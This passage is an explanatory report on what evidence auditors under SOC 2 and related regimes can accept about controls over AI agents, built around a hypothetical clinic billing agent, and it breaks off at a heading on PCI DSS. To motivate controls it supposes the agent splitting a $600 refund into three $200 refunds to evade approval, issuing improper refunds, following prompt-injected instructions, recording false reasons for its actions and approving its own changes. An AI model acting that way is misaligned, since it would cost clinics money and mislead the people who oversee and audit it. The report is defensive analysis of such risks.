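# What Evidence of Control Compliance Audits Accept for Autonomous AI Agents

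## What an audit tests and what counts as evidence

A control is a measure an organisation uses to keep a stated risk within bounds, and an audit is an independent examination of those controls. A control may be a procedure, such as a manager's approval of every large payment, or a piece of technology, such as a database permission that keeps billing staff out of medical notes. Customers, card networks and regulators rely on audits because they cannot inspect a company's systems themselves. In the United States, companies that handle other people's data commonly face SOC 2, under which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls; PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard; and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Banks also answer to their supervisors for the models they use in making decisions.

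Companies now run AI agents inside systems that fall under these rules. An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions, such as looking up a record or issuing a refund, and carries them out through tools. Auditors developed their methods for people, who follow procedures with occasional lapses, and for conventional software, which executes the same instructions every time. An agent fits neither description well, so evidence that would satisfy an auditor about a clerk or a payroll program may show much less about an agent.

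Suppose a software company sells medical clinics a billing agent. The agent reads patient accounts, answers questions about bills, refunds up to $200 to a card and passes requests for larger refunds to a person at the clinic. The company rents access to the agent's language model from an AI developer. Before signing a contract, a clinic's managers want evidence beyond the company's word that the agent will not leak records or give money away.

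### The parts of an assurance engagement

Such a reason could come from what accountants call an assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) lists five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report with the conclusion. In the billing case, the software company is the responsible party because it answers for the system. An outside accountant is the assessor. The clinics are the intended users, who rely on the conclusion but take no part in the work. The subject matter is the company's controls over the agent, and the criteria are the published standards the assessor measures them against.

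According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the subject matter must allow consistent evaluation against them. "Only named engineers can change the production system" easily meets this standard, but two competent assessors could read the same conversations and disagree about whether "the agent treats patients appropriately", at least until someone defines "appropriately". Where the criteria do not suit the whole subject, the IAASB allows an assessor to evaluate only the part they do suit, and the report may then need to make clear that it excludes the rest. A clinic that sees only the word "audited" on a vendor's website will not learn what was excluded.

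In an attestation engagement, someone other than the assessor, usually the company's management, first evaluates the subject against the criteria and makes a claim about the result. The assessor then gathers evidence on whether that claim is materially wrong. In a direct engagement, the assessor also evaluates the subject. The assessor's conclusion covers only what the claim and the criteria cover.

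How much evidence the assessor needs depends on the strength of the conclusion. In an examination under US attestation standards, the accountant obtains reasonable assurance, the same level as in an audit of financial statements. In a review, the accountant does less work and obtains limited assurance. A review uses the same kind of evidence as an examination, but less of it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising these standards, partly to correct the idea that the kind of evidence differs, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). If the AICPA adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

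### Attestation, certification, investigation and supervision

The regimes that might apply to an agent differ in who reviews the evidence, who requests the review, and who sees the result. SOC 2 is an attestation, in which the software company hires an accountant, management makes a claim about the company's controls, and the accountant's report goes to customers. The report covers either a single date or a period of months, depending on its type.

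Certification is a pass-or-fail assessment of a product or organisation against a fixed list of requirements. AIUC-1, a recent standard for AI agents, works this way, and accredited firms do the assessments. PCI DSS is similar. Card networks impose its detailed requirements by contract, and a Qualified Security Assessor checks compliance, though many smaller businesses assess themselves.

HIPAA has no official certificate. A company must assess its own risks and document what it did about them. The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services may demand those documents, often to investigate a particular failure after a complaint or a breach, and it can impose penalties.

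Bank supervision, by contrast, is continuous. Examiners from the federal banking agencies review how a bank manages its models, and they have long expected validation, in which people independent of a model's developers check its design and performance. The examiners share their findings with the bank in confidence, so a bank's customer cannot ask for their view of the bank's agent the way a clinic can ask its vendor for a SOC 2 report or a certificate.

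In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting-software company Caseware says her side of the business prefers the term "evaluation report" for work on AI systems, because many places regulate the word "assurance".

### Four ways to test a control

The fullest public account of how auditors test a control is in *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing US public companies' controls over financial reporting. Accountants issue SOC 2 reports under the AICPA's attestation standards instead, but the same reasoning applies to them.

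An auditor first considers a control's design, which means asking whether the control would prevent or detect the relevant errors and fraud if competent and authorised people operated it as prescribed. Suppose the control is that a clinic employee approves every refund above $200. An auditor might object that the agent could settle one $600 request with three refunds of $200, none of which would reach the employee. The control could therefore fail in design even if the approval step worked correctly for every refund that reached it.

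Auditors separately test operating effectiveness, which is whether the control worked as designed throughout the period. Under *FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal information systems, the auditor also checks implementation, which is whether the control exists and is in use. To assess operating effectiveness, the auditor then considers whether the organisation applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means". The IAASB's international standard, *ISA 330*, has nearly the same list. The phrase "by what means" allows for software, and presumably for an agent.

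For evidence the auditor has four kinds of test, which the PCAOB ranks from weakest to strongest:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the clinic's billing manager whether she approves refunds above $200.
- Observation: the auditor watches her approve one.
- Inspection: the auditor pulls the records of past refunds and looks for her approval on each.
- Re-performance: the auditor carries out the control independently, checking the refund against the patient's account and comparing the result with hers.

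Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The manager may describe the written procedure even though her practice has drifted from it. She may have forgotten the week she was on leave, or have reasons not to mention it. The Journal of Accountancy notes that the rule applies even to the weaker conclusion of a review. It also applies to asking the billing agent whether it follows the refund policy. That is a poor form of inquiry, because a language model can generate a confident description of the policy whether or not its past actions matched.

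AS 2201 requires the auditor to test a control directly, because the absence of errors does not establish that the control works. If no clinic lost money to a bad refund during a quarter, the approval step may have stopped bad refunds, or nobody may have requested one.

### How auditors sample

When a control operates too often for the auditor to check every instance, the auditor draws a sample from the full list, so that every instance has a chance of selection, and generalises to the whole. For a manual control that people operate many times a day, 25 instances is a common starting point. Linford & Co, an audit firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, gives the example of a company with 389 employees who are all supposed to attend security training. The auditor checks 25 of them. If one did not attend, the auditor expands the sample to 40, and after a second miss to 60. After a third miss,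 the auditor stops testing and the control fails. For a monthly reconciliation, the firm checks three months, and a single lapse fails the control.

Practice varies considerably around that figure. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, published in 2023 by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compared the methods of seven large firms. For controls that operate several times a day, the firms' samples ranged from 10 to 60, on the assumption that the auditor would find no deviations. For weekly controls the minimum was 4 to 11, and for quarterly ones 1 to 3. One firm did not base its sample sizes on a statistical model.

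The other firms' numbers rest on modest statistical requirements. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that most would tolerate a deviation rate of 5 to 10 percent, usually with 90 to 95 percent confidence. Those inputs give samples of 22 to 59 when the auditor expects no deviations. If a control failed 9 percent of the time, a sample of 25 would still contain no failures almost one time in ten. When a deviation does turn up, two of the firms would double the sample if that seemed worthwhile, while another usually would not, reasoning that a larger sample would probably turn up more deviations.

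This is good enough for most business controls. The PCAOB states that a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates, and a company usually has other controls behind it. But a clinic that would accept one missed signature in twenty might not accept one disclosure of a patient's record in twenty, and the sample size alone does not distinguish between these failures.

### The test of one

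Auditors test automated controls differently. Suppose the company writes the $200 limit into the refund tool itself, as a line of ordinary code that rejects any larger amount, whatever the language model outputs. To test this enforced limit, the auditor reads the setting, submits a $201 refund, and confirms that the tool rejects it. Auditors call this a test of one, and submitting another 24 refunds would add little because the same code checks each one.

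The justification is that software behaves consistently. An article in the Journal of Accountancy cites the "inherent consistency of IT processing" as grounds for less testing, with follow-up checks that the control still works. The Australian standard *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (AUASB, 2021) lists the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" among the benefits of information technology for a business. Open Exam Prep's *22.2 IT General Controls and Application Controls*, a study guide for accountancy candidates, states that one test is usually enough if the controls over software changes were effective for the full period.

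This reasoning depends mainly on that condition. If any engineer could edit the refund tool without being noticed, a test in March would not be evidence of how the tool worked in June. The auditor therefore also tests the controls over who can change the software, who approves changes, and who has access to the running system. Where these controls are effective, the PCAOB also allows what it calls benchmarking. The auditor establishes a baseline, then verifies in later years that the automated control has not changed instead of repeating the test. Benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, in an application that changes little and has reliable records of when each program went into production.

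Even conventional software can start producing wrong results while its code stays the same. An interest calculation may depend on a table of rates, and errors in the table will make its results wrong. A program may also depend on an assumption about its inputs, as in the PCAOB's example of a control designed for positive amounts that stops working when credits enter the file. The three $200 refunds are a similar failure, because the code checks each refund correctly but its designer assumed that one request would produce one refund.

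### Where a language model departs from the assumption

Now suppose the $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the instructions the model receives with every conversation, with no code to enforce it. An auditor asks the agent for a $250 refund, and the agent correctly passes the request to a person. That single test establishes much less than it would if code enforced the limit.

The same request to an AI agent can produce a referral to a person one day and a refund the next. This happens because the underlying language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and, in ordinary use, picks among the candidates partly at random. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a hosted model may still give different answers to identical input because the way its servers group requests together causes small numerical differences.

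Sensitivity to wording is the more serious difficulty, and it would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same words. The test of one works on the refund tool because the code handles every amount over 200 in the same way, so one such amount can stand for the rest. A language model has no visible grouping of this kind. "I was charged twice" and "there are two identical payments on my statement" are the same complaint, and a conventional refund form would record both under one code, but the model receives them as different inputs and may handle them differently. A long conversation, a second language, an angry tone or an instruction hidden in an uploaded document also changes the input.

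The AI developer can also replace the model without changing the product name, and the software company's own change log would not record it. The PCAOB regards benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software when the buyer cannot alter the source code, since changes are then unlikely. That reasoning fails here because the billing company's supplier can change the model, and may do so often, even though the billing company cannot. Some developers offer fixed versions that a customer can keep for a time, and an auditor would reasonably want to see one in use. The company's instructions to the model need the same protection as the table of interest rates, because an edit to one sentence can change what the agent does without any change to the program.

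An auditor could treat the agent as a clerk and sample its decisions, which is probably the better fit. The factors the PCAOB lists as raising a control's risk include complexity, the significance of the judgments involved, and changes in the key people who perform it; automation ordinarily lowers the risk. An agent that decides whether a patient is owed money is automated but also exercises judgment, and a new model version is rather like replacing the whole billing department. Sampling 25 refunds and checking each against the patient's account would give evidence about those refunds. If the developer changed the model halfway through the quarter, though, the auditor would have two populations to sample. Running the agent again on an old request adds little, since a second answer does not establish why the agent gave the first.

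### Four claims about the billing agent

The software company might make four claims to a clinic:

1. Who may use it: only clinic staff and patients who have signed in can open a conversation with the agent.
2. What it can reach: the agent can read billing accounts but not medical notes, and the refund tool rejects any amount above $200.
3. What it did last quarter: a person approved every refund above $200 that the clinics paid between July and September.
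4. What it will do in new situations: the agent will not disclose one patient's account to another, or refund money the clinic does not owe, however a patient words the request.

Claims 1 to 3 are control claims, and auditors have methods for testing them. For the first, the auditor inspects the list of users and tries to get in without an account. The second concerns permissions and a limit enforced by ordinary software, so testing one instance is enough, provided the company controls changes. For the third, the auditor obtains the complete list of large refunds and checks a sample for approvals.

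Only the fourth is a behavioural claim, meaning one about what the agent will or will not do, including in situations that have not come up yet. Audit sampling needs a population in which every item has a chance of selection. An auditor can sample last quarter's refunds this way, but not the messages patients might type next year. A clean sample of last quarter's conversations is still some evidence of how the agent will behave, particularly if the model and the patients stay much the same. That evidence is weakest for the cases a clinic worries about most, such as a patient's former husband who knows her date of birth and has a plausible story.

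A company can sometimes turn a behavioural claim into a control claim. If the software ties each conversation to the signed-in patient's account and the agent cannot open any other, it hardly matters whether the agent would disclose another patient's account to that patient. The auditor can test the restriction like any other permission. This does not work for everything the agent does. A $150 refund to a patient who isn't owed one is within the limit and the agent's permissions, and it appears in the log as an ordinary transaction. The same is true of refusing a refund to a patient who paid twice. Whether the agent makes the right decision in these cases depends on how the model handles each request.

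Accountants who work on AI similarly distinguish assurance over governance (how a company manages its system) from assurance over functionality (what the system does). In the Journal of Accountancy, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects functionality engagements mostly at companies that develop AI and governance engagements more at companies that deploy it. The fourth claim would be hard to audit under that division, because the developer can test its model at length but has never seen the clinics' refund rules, while the billing company has the rules but rents a model it cannot inspect.

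## SOC 2: the current criteria and the 2027 draft

A clinic that wants evidence about the billing agent will probably start by asking the software company for its SOC 2 report. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says that SOC 2 is an examination, not a certification. Examined companies have not all met the same list of requirements, so two vendors can display the same "SOC 2 certified" badge after examinations that had little in common.

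### Report types and categories

A Type 1 report covers a single date. The accountant gives an opinion on whether management described its system fairly and whether the controls were suitably designed on that date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. It also lists each control with the accountant's test and the result, so a clinic might read that the accountant checked 25 access approvals and found one missing. The overall opinion can still be clean if the company met the criterion despite the lapse.

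A Type 1 report dated June 30 could show that the refund tool had a $200 limit on that day. It would not show whether clinic staff approved the larger refunds in July, or whether the limit was still in place in August. The company may change the agent's model and instructions several times a year, so a Type 2 report is much more useful to the clinic.

The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the other four are optional, according to *SOC 2*, a reference guide from the compliance vendor ControlForge. *What's New With SOC 2*, from the accounting firm KSM, notes that the software company chooses which to include. The billing company could therefore obtain a clean report on security alone, without any examination of processing integrity, the category closest to whether the agent makes correct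 refunds.

The security criteria are short statements of what controls should achieve, numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2. The AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion to illustrate what meeting it may involve. Tevora, a security consultancy, confirmed in August 2026 that the 2017 criteria, with points of focus revised in 2022, still applied.

An accountant must ordinarily consider whether criteria suit the subject, but for SOC 2 the attestation standards largely settle this in advance. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explains that, under those standards, criteria from a body designated by the AICPA's council are "by definition, considered suitable". An accountant examining the billing company can therefore use criteria that predate AI agents without first showing that they suit an agent.

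### How management's promises set the test

Many of the criteria end with a phrase such as "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are mainly the company's service commitments, which are its promises to customers about the system, and the system requirements that follow from them (EY, *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria*, 2022). Management must disclose the principal commitments in its description of the system.

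Suppose one billing vendor promises clinics only that it will "restrict access to billing data to authorised users", while a competitor also promises that its agent will "issue refunds only where the clinic's refund rules allow them". The same criterion calls for more controls at the competitor because it has a further objective to meet. The vendor that promises less has an easier examination, since the accountant has less to test and fewer chances to find a deviation.

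The AICPA's guidance offers some protection against a vendor that promises one thing to customers and another to its accountant. KSM describes the guidance as clarifying the accountant's obligation over accurate disclosure of the commitments. If every clinic's contract contained the promise about refund rules, an accountant would have good grounds to object to a description that omitted it. It is less clear whether the accountant could object if the promise appeared only as a slogan on the vendor's website.

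The commitments also help determine whether the agent is part of the examination. According to KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session for companies and accountants, AI may be relevant through the system itself, the service commitments or the system requirements. The billing agent is clearly relevant because it is the product. A coding assistant that the company's engineers use is a less clear case, although it may matter to the controls over software changes.

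### Access: CC6.1 to CC6.3

The access criteria fit an agent fairly well. CC6.1 covers the technical protection of information, and its points of focus already include identifying and authenticating "persons, infrastructure, and software". The AICPA wrote this with ordinary programs in mind, but the billing agent can also have an account and a password-like credential.

For CC6.1, the company can show the accountant that the agent has its own account, that its credential expires after a short time, and that engineers store it in a restricted vault. The credential should also be scoped to give access only to what the agent needs. The accountant can read the database permissions, use the agent's credential to request a medical note, and confirm that the database refuses. The test of one works here because ordinary software enforces the limit.

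Under CC6.2, the company authorises users before giving them credentials and removes the credentials when the authorisation ends. For employees, an accountant typically takes the personnel department's list of people who left during the period and checks when each one lost access. Personnel departments don't keep such a list for agents, so the company needs an inventory of its agents, with a named owner, an approval and a retirement date for each. Without it, the accountant has no complete population to sample from and could miss an old version of the billing agent that nobody switched off and that still has a working credential.

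CC6.3 adds least privilege, meaning no more access than the job requires, and segregation of duties, meaning no one party should control every step of a sensitive transaction. The billing agent may request a $600 refund, but its account must not have permission to approve it. Suitable evidence would be the list of accounts that can approve refunds and a record of someone reviewing the agent's permissions each quarter. The accountant can also test this by submitting a refund request and trying to approve it with the agent's credential.

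### The attribution problem

Suppose a clinic finds that a patient received an unexplained $180 refund in August. The payment log shows that an account called "billing-service" issued it at 2:14 p.m. The clinic's AI agent uses that account, as does a program that corrects duplicate charges, and four engineers know the credential. The log is accurate, but it does not show who or what issued the refund.

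The company might instead let the agent work under the login of whichever clinic employee is using it. The log would then show that Maria in the billing office issued the refund, although she may have asked the agent only to look up a balance. This is arguably worse than the shared account, because the log names the wrong person. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, describes agents that borrow a human identity as a blind spot in SOC 2 access management.

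Once the agent has its own account, the log shows that the agent issued the refund. But an agent cannot be held accountable for a mistake, and CC1.5 calls for a company to hold individuals accountable for their control responsibilities. That criterion comes from the internal-control framework of COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations that also published guidance on generative AI in February 2026.

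For each refund, a useful record would connect:

- the agent's own account and the employee who owns it;
- the patient or clinic employee whose request started the conversation;
- the tool call, with the amount and the patient account;
- the version of the model and of its instructions;
- the approval, if the refund needed one, and the name of the person who gave it.

An accountant can test this by sampling refunds from the payment processor's records and tracing each one back to a conversation and an owner. Starting from the agent's log would be a weaker test, because a refund missing from the log could not be selected. The refund tool should log each call as it happens, since a language model's summary of its own actions can be wrong.

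Some companies also have the model record a reason for each action. These reasons may help an accountant spot odd cases, but the accountant should be wary of treating them as explanations, because the model can write "duplicate charge confirmed" without having compared the two charges. With a complete record, an accountant can trace the $180 to the employee accountable for it, but somebody still has to check whether the clinic owed the money.

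### Monitoring: CC7.2

Under CC7.2, a company monitors its systems for anomalies that may indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and analyses what it finds. One point of focus covers "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", which is close to the risk with an agent. The billing agent has legitimate access to the refund tool but might use it in unauthorized ways.

The company might set an alert for several refunds in one conversation, which would catch the $600 request that the agent splits into three. Other alerts could cover a sudden rise in refunds, repeated attempts to open a forbidden record, and prompt injection, which is text in an uploaded document that looks like an instruction to the model. Roval AI's *SOC 2 for AI agents*, a vendor's guide to auditors' likely questions, places monitoring for prompt injection under CC7.2. As evidence, the accountant can inspect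 the alert settings, sample the alerts and read the tickets in which staff investigated them.

Those tickets cover only the cases that the monitoring caught. If the agent politely refunds $150 to a patient who isn't owed it, in a conversation of normal length, there may be no anomaly to detect, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the refund was correct. The company could estimate how much its monitoring misses by planting test cases, such as twenty improper refund requests a month, and recording how many raise an alert. CC7.2 does not require this, but if the company makes it a control, the accountant can test whether it was done and read the results.

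Many companies will want to have a second language model read the conversations and flag bad ones. This is probably sensible, but testing a control on a single instance (a "test of one") works no better for the second model than for the agent.

### Change management: CC8.1

CC8.1 covers the authorisation, testing, approval and implementation of changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". A new model version clearly counts as a software change. The agent's written instructions could count as software or as a procedure, and editing them can change whom the agent refunds.

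The normal evidence is a ticket, which for a model change would name the old and new versions, the requester, the tests, the approver and the release date. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* includes versioning of all model changes among the procedures a company may use against a model's gradual decline. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* emphasises that nobody should approve or test their own work. That principle would apply to an engineer who edits the agent's instructions, and to a coding agent that writes a change and then approves it.

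To sample the tickets, an accountant needs a complete list of changes. A company's release system usually lists changes to its own code, but it may not list changes to the model if the software requests "the latest version" from the AI developer. One test is to collect every model identifier in the tool-call logs for the period and look for a matching ticket. An identifier without a ticket is a deviation. This test works only if the developer gives each version a distinct identifier.

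It is harder to judge whether testing before release is adequate. A reasonable control might require that, before any change to the model or its instructions, the product manager run the agent on 300 past billing requests with known correct outcomes and block the release if it gets more than three refunds wrong. An accountant can confirm that the manager ran the tests each time and respected the threshold, but the criterion doesn't specify the number of requests or the error limit. An accountant could object that the design is weak, for example because none of the requests comes from an angry or dishonest patient, but would need some knowledge of language models to do so. KPMG's session includes the engagement team's competence among the AI issues that a SOC examination raises.

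### Vendors and the carve-out method

CC9.2 requires the company to assess and manage the risks from its vendors and business partners. For the billing agent, the most important vendor is the AI developer that supplies the model. The company can show a written risk assessment, a contract that limits what the developer may do with patients' messages, a promise from the developer to give notice before it retires a model version, and the developer's own SOC 2 report with notes from the person who reviewed it.

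The billing company's report may still exclude the developer's controls. When a company needs a supplier's controls to meet its commitments, accountants call the supplier a subservice organisation, and management can present it in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the accountant tests them too. The supplier must cooperate and provide its own written assertion, which a large AI developer has little reason to do for one customer among thousands.

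Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier's service but leaves out the supplier's controls. Management lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, and the accountant states in the report that the examination did not cover them. The billing company still has to monitor the developer, and the accountant can test that monitoring. Cloud hosting companies have been handled this way in SOC 2 reports for years. The method works fairly well for them because a clinic can obtain the hosting company's own report, which covers the data-centre controls that the first report assumed.

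With an AI developer, the same step may produce no useful evidence. The developer's SOC 2 report covers its commitments to its customers, which probably concern matters such as the security and availability of its service. The developer has not promised that its model will apply a clinic's refund rules correctly. A clinic could read both reports, find both opinions clean, and still have no evidence of how the agent decides who gets a refund.

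Management may also decide that the developer is a vendor, not a subservice organisation, arguing that the company's own controls are enough to meet its commitments. The report then need not list any assumed controls at the developer. That argument is plausible when the company relies mostly on enforced limits, but much less so when it relies on the model's judgment.

The description may also list controls that the company expects its customers to operate. If one of these is "the clinic reviews all refunds weekly", the accountant's conclusion assumes that the clinic does these reviews.

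### Can a company have a behavioural promise examined?

A vendor could try to use the processing integrity category to cover an agent's decisions. Under the AICPA's definition, system processing should be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised to meet the vendor's objectives. The vendor's commitments set those objectives, and the definition does not rule out a commitment about an agent's decisions.

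Suppose the billing company promises that "the agent will issue refunds only where the clinic's refund rules allow them". It would first have to specify what that means. Criterion PI1.1 concerns information about processing, including product specifications. Here the specification would need each clinic's rules in writing, a way to settle unclear cases, and a tolerable error rate, which the company might set at 1 percent, because the clerk that the agent replaced was not expected to be perfect either.

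The next step is a control that measures the agent against the specification. Each month, an experienced biller at the company could take a random sample of refunds, decide independently whether the clinic owed each one, and report the errors. If the biller found no errors in 300 refunds, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of that month's refunds were wrong. Management would commit to withdrawing a model version that exceeded the limit. This control is a form of output validation, which Baker Tilly suggests, along with model testing, for AI under processing integrity.

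The accountant would then test the control by checking that the biller drew the samples from a complete list, re-performing some of the reviews, and confirming that management acted on bad results. If the tests went well, the accountant could conclude that the controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting the commitment during the period. This would improve on a report on security alone because the clinic would have independently checked, quantitative evidence about the agent's decisions.

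The monthly sample includes only refunds that the agent paid, so it would miss a patient who was wrongly refused unless the company sampled refusals too. A clean sample from September also gives little assurance if dishonest patients discover in October that a certain story gets them a refund.

Rare and serious failures are even harder to rule out by sampling. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent improperly discloses a record in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no disclosure. No sample could prove that the agent will "never" disclose a record. The company would do better to have ordinary software restrict each conversation to one patient's account. Where that isn't possible, the company could promise to have specialists attack the agent before each release. An accountant could verify that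 the attacks took place and that engineers fixed what the specialists found. That evidence would support a narrower claim, about the company's testing rather than what the agent will do.

A company can have a behavioural commitment examined if it expresses the commitment as a rate over a defined set of past decisions. Most companies have a fairly strong reason not to, because the commitment adds cost, gives the accountant something to find wrong, and may lead a customer to sue. Unless clinics start asking for such commitments, vendors will probably continue to promise secure access without promising anything about the agent's judgment.

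### The October 2026 exposure draft

The AICPA is proposing to revise the criteria (news release dated October 28, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) is the fullest public summary. The draft would reorganise the criteria, combine those that overlap, remove some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. KPMG expects the revised criteria to be designed specifically for SOC 2 and its public counterpart, SOC 3.

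The draft addresses AI through new points of focus. Umesh lists AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management, and risks from automated decision-making. The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt them early. A company that reports on calendar years and does not adopt early might not give its customers a report on the new criteria until early 2029.

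These items are points of focus, not criteria, which matters because the AICPA's text for the current version does not require an assessment of whether a company addresses each point. Baker Tilly likewise says in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that the test is whether the controls materially meet the criteria. TrustNet's *AICPA Updates SOC 2 Guidance* is a little stricter, saying that the company and its assessor must consider every point but may set aside the irrelevant ones. Wolf & Company goes further, describing the 2022 points of focus as introducing "new control requirements".

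Wolf & Company's wording overstates the rules, though it may be close to how some examinations work. EY observed that the 2022 revision did not change the criteria, but that companies might still need to change their controls. An accountant can easily turn a point of focus into a question, and a company that can't answer it is in an awkward position.

To address prompt manipulation, one billing company might filter incoming documents for hidden instructions and test the filter monthly. Another might have no filter and argue that a manipulated agent can do little harm because software restricts it to one patient's account and $200. An accountant could reasonably accept either approach. A third company that had never considered prompt manipulation would have difficulty showing that it had assessed its risks. But if its other controls met the criterion, the missing filter alone would not lead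 to a qualified opinion (one with a stated exception).

If the AICPA made resistance to prompt manipulation a criterion, every company whose examination included that criterion would need controls that met it, and the report would show the accountant's tests of those controls. As a point of focus, it may not appear in the report at all, because SOC 2 reports normally match controls to criteria rather than to points of focus. A clinic reading the report may therefore be unable to tell how thoroughly the accountant considered prompt manipulation.

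Model monitoring is the listed topic closest to the agent's actual decisions. But a company could plausibly respond with a chart of refunds per day, which some accountants would accept even though it wouldn't show whether the refunds were right. A point of focus that mentioned measured error rates would be more useful to clinics, and the comment period is an opportunity to ask for one.

The AICPA followed in November with proposed changes to the description criteria, which date from 2018 and separately govern how management describes its system in the report. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026) announced the consultation. The description criteria may matter as much for agents as the criteria for controls, because the description is where a clinic would learn that the product contains an agent, which tools the agent can use, and whether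 the examination leaves out the model's developer. A company that had to disclose those facts could not easily present an agent as ordinary billing software.

The AICPA has also joined the company behind AIUC-1 in a combined offering for buyers who want the agent's behaviour tested now (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### "Fast and easy" reports

All of this assumes that an accountant does the work. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) reports concern among SOC specialists that some accountants do not. Dozens of technology vendors sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2, and the specialists agree that the tools can save time. Some vendors also promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours and send their customers to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien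 of Schellman, a firm that performs SOC examinations, says any five reports from such a firm are identical except for the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed accountant may rely too heavily on inquiry.

Template reports are a particular problem for agents because a list of controls written for conventional software will cover employee accounts, backups and code changes but may omit model versions and tool calls. A billing company could follow the template honestly, pass every test, and receive a clean report that hardly mentions its agent.

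In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the compliance start-up Delve fabricated evidence and generated auditors' conclusions for audit firms that merely signed them. If this is accurate, hundreds of companies may have reports that do not reflect real controls or testing, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denies the allegations, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

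The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to reviewers. According to the alert, reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may compare about five engagements from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning they did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or submit completed work to an outside reviewer. Starting June 1, the AICPA planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews.

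Independence is the other concern. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that let a tool provider limit the scope, timing or evidence. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* identifies undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats in these arrangements.

Comparing five reports should be a good way to catch copied work. It is less likely to reveal that a careful accountant tested the billing company's access controls but didn't think to ask which model version was running in August. A peer reviewer would need to understand agents to notice that omission.

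### How much outsiders can know

Researchers cannot easily establish how often SOC 2 reports on AI agents include a model-version ticket, because accountants restrict the reports to specified parties who understand the system, such as customers. A company may publish a SOC 3 report instead, but that is a summary without the detailed tests.

Much of the public information about how auditors work comes from businesses with something to sell. Baker Tilly, EY, KPMG, KSM and Wolf & Company are accounting firms, while Roval AI and ControlForge sell to companies preparing for an audit. Their descriptions of the criteria are often useful, but these businesses have an incentive to overstate the requirements. Roval AI, for example, writes in its guide that every agent "must" have a unique identity. That is good advice and makes attribution much easier, but the criteria contain no such rule for agents.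 Roval AI also puts managing model providers under CC6.6, which concerns threats from outside the system's boundaries, although the criterion for vendors is CC9.2.

The warnings about cheap reports come largely from established firms that compete with the firms selling them. Sean Linton, who chairs the SOC 2 Working Group, is a partner at EisnerAmper and speaks openly about fee pressure. The warnings may still be right, and the AICPA's decision to change its peer-review guidance suggests that it takes them seriously, but nobody outside the profession has measured how common the problem is.

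Unlike a researcher, a clinic can ask its vendor for the full report. It can look in the list of tests for the agent's account, the approvals of large refunds and the tickets for model changes, and check in the description whether management carved out the AI developer. If the report mentions none of these, the accountant may well have examined the billing system but not its agent.

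## PCI DSS: an agent that handles card payments

The billing agent sends refunds to patients' cards, so the software company must also meet the card industry's security rules. The major card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006 to write one set of rules for everyone who handles card data. The current version is 4.0.1 of the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). PCI DSS sets the same detailed requirements for every company and includes testing procedures for the assessor to follow, whereas a SOC 2 examination largely tests a company against its own management's promises.

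### Who must comply and who checks

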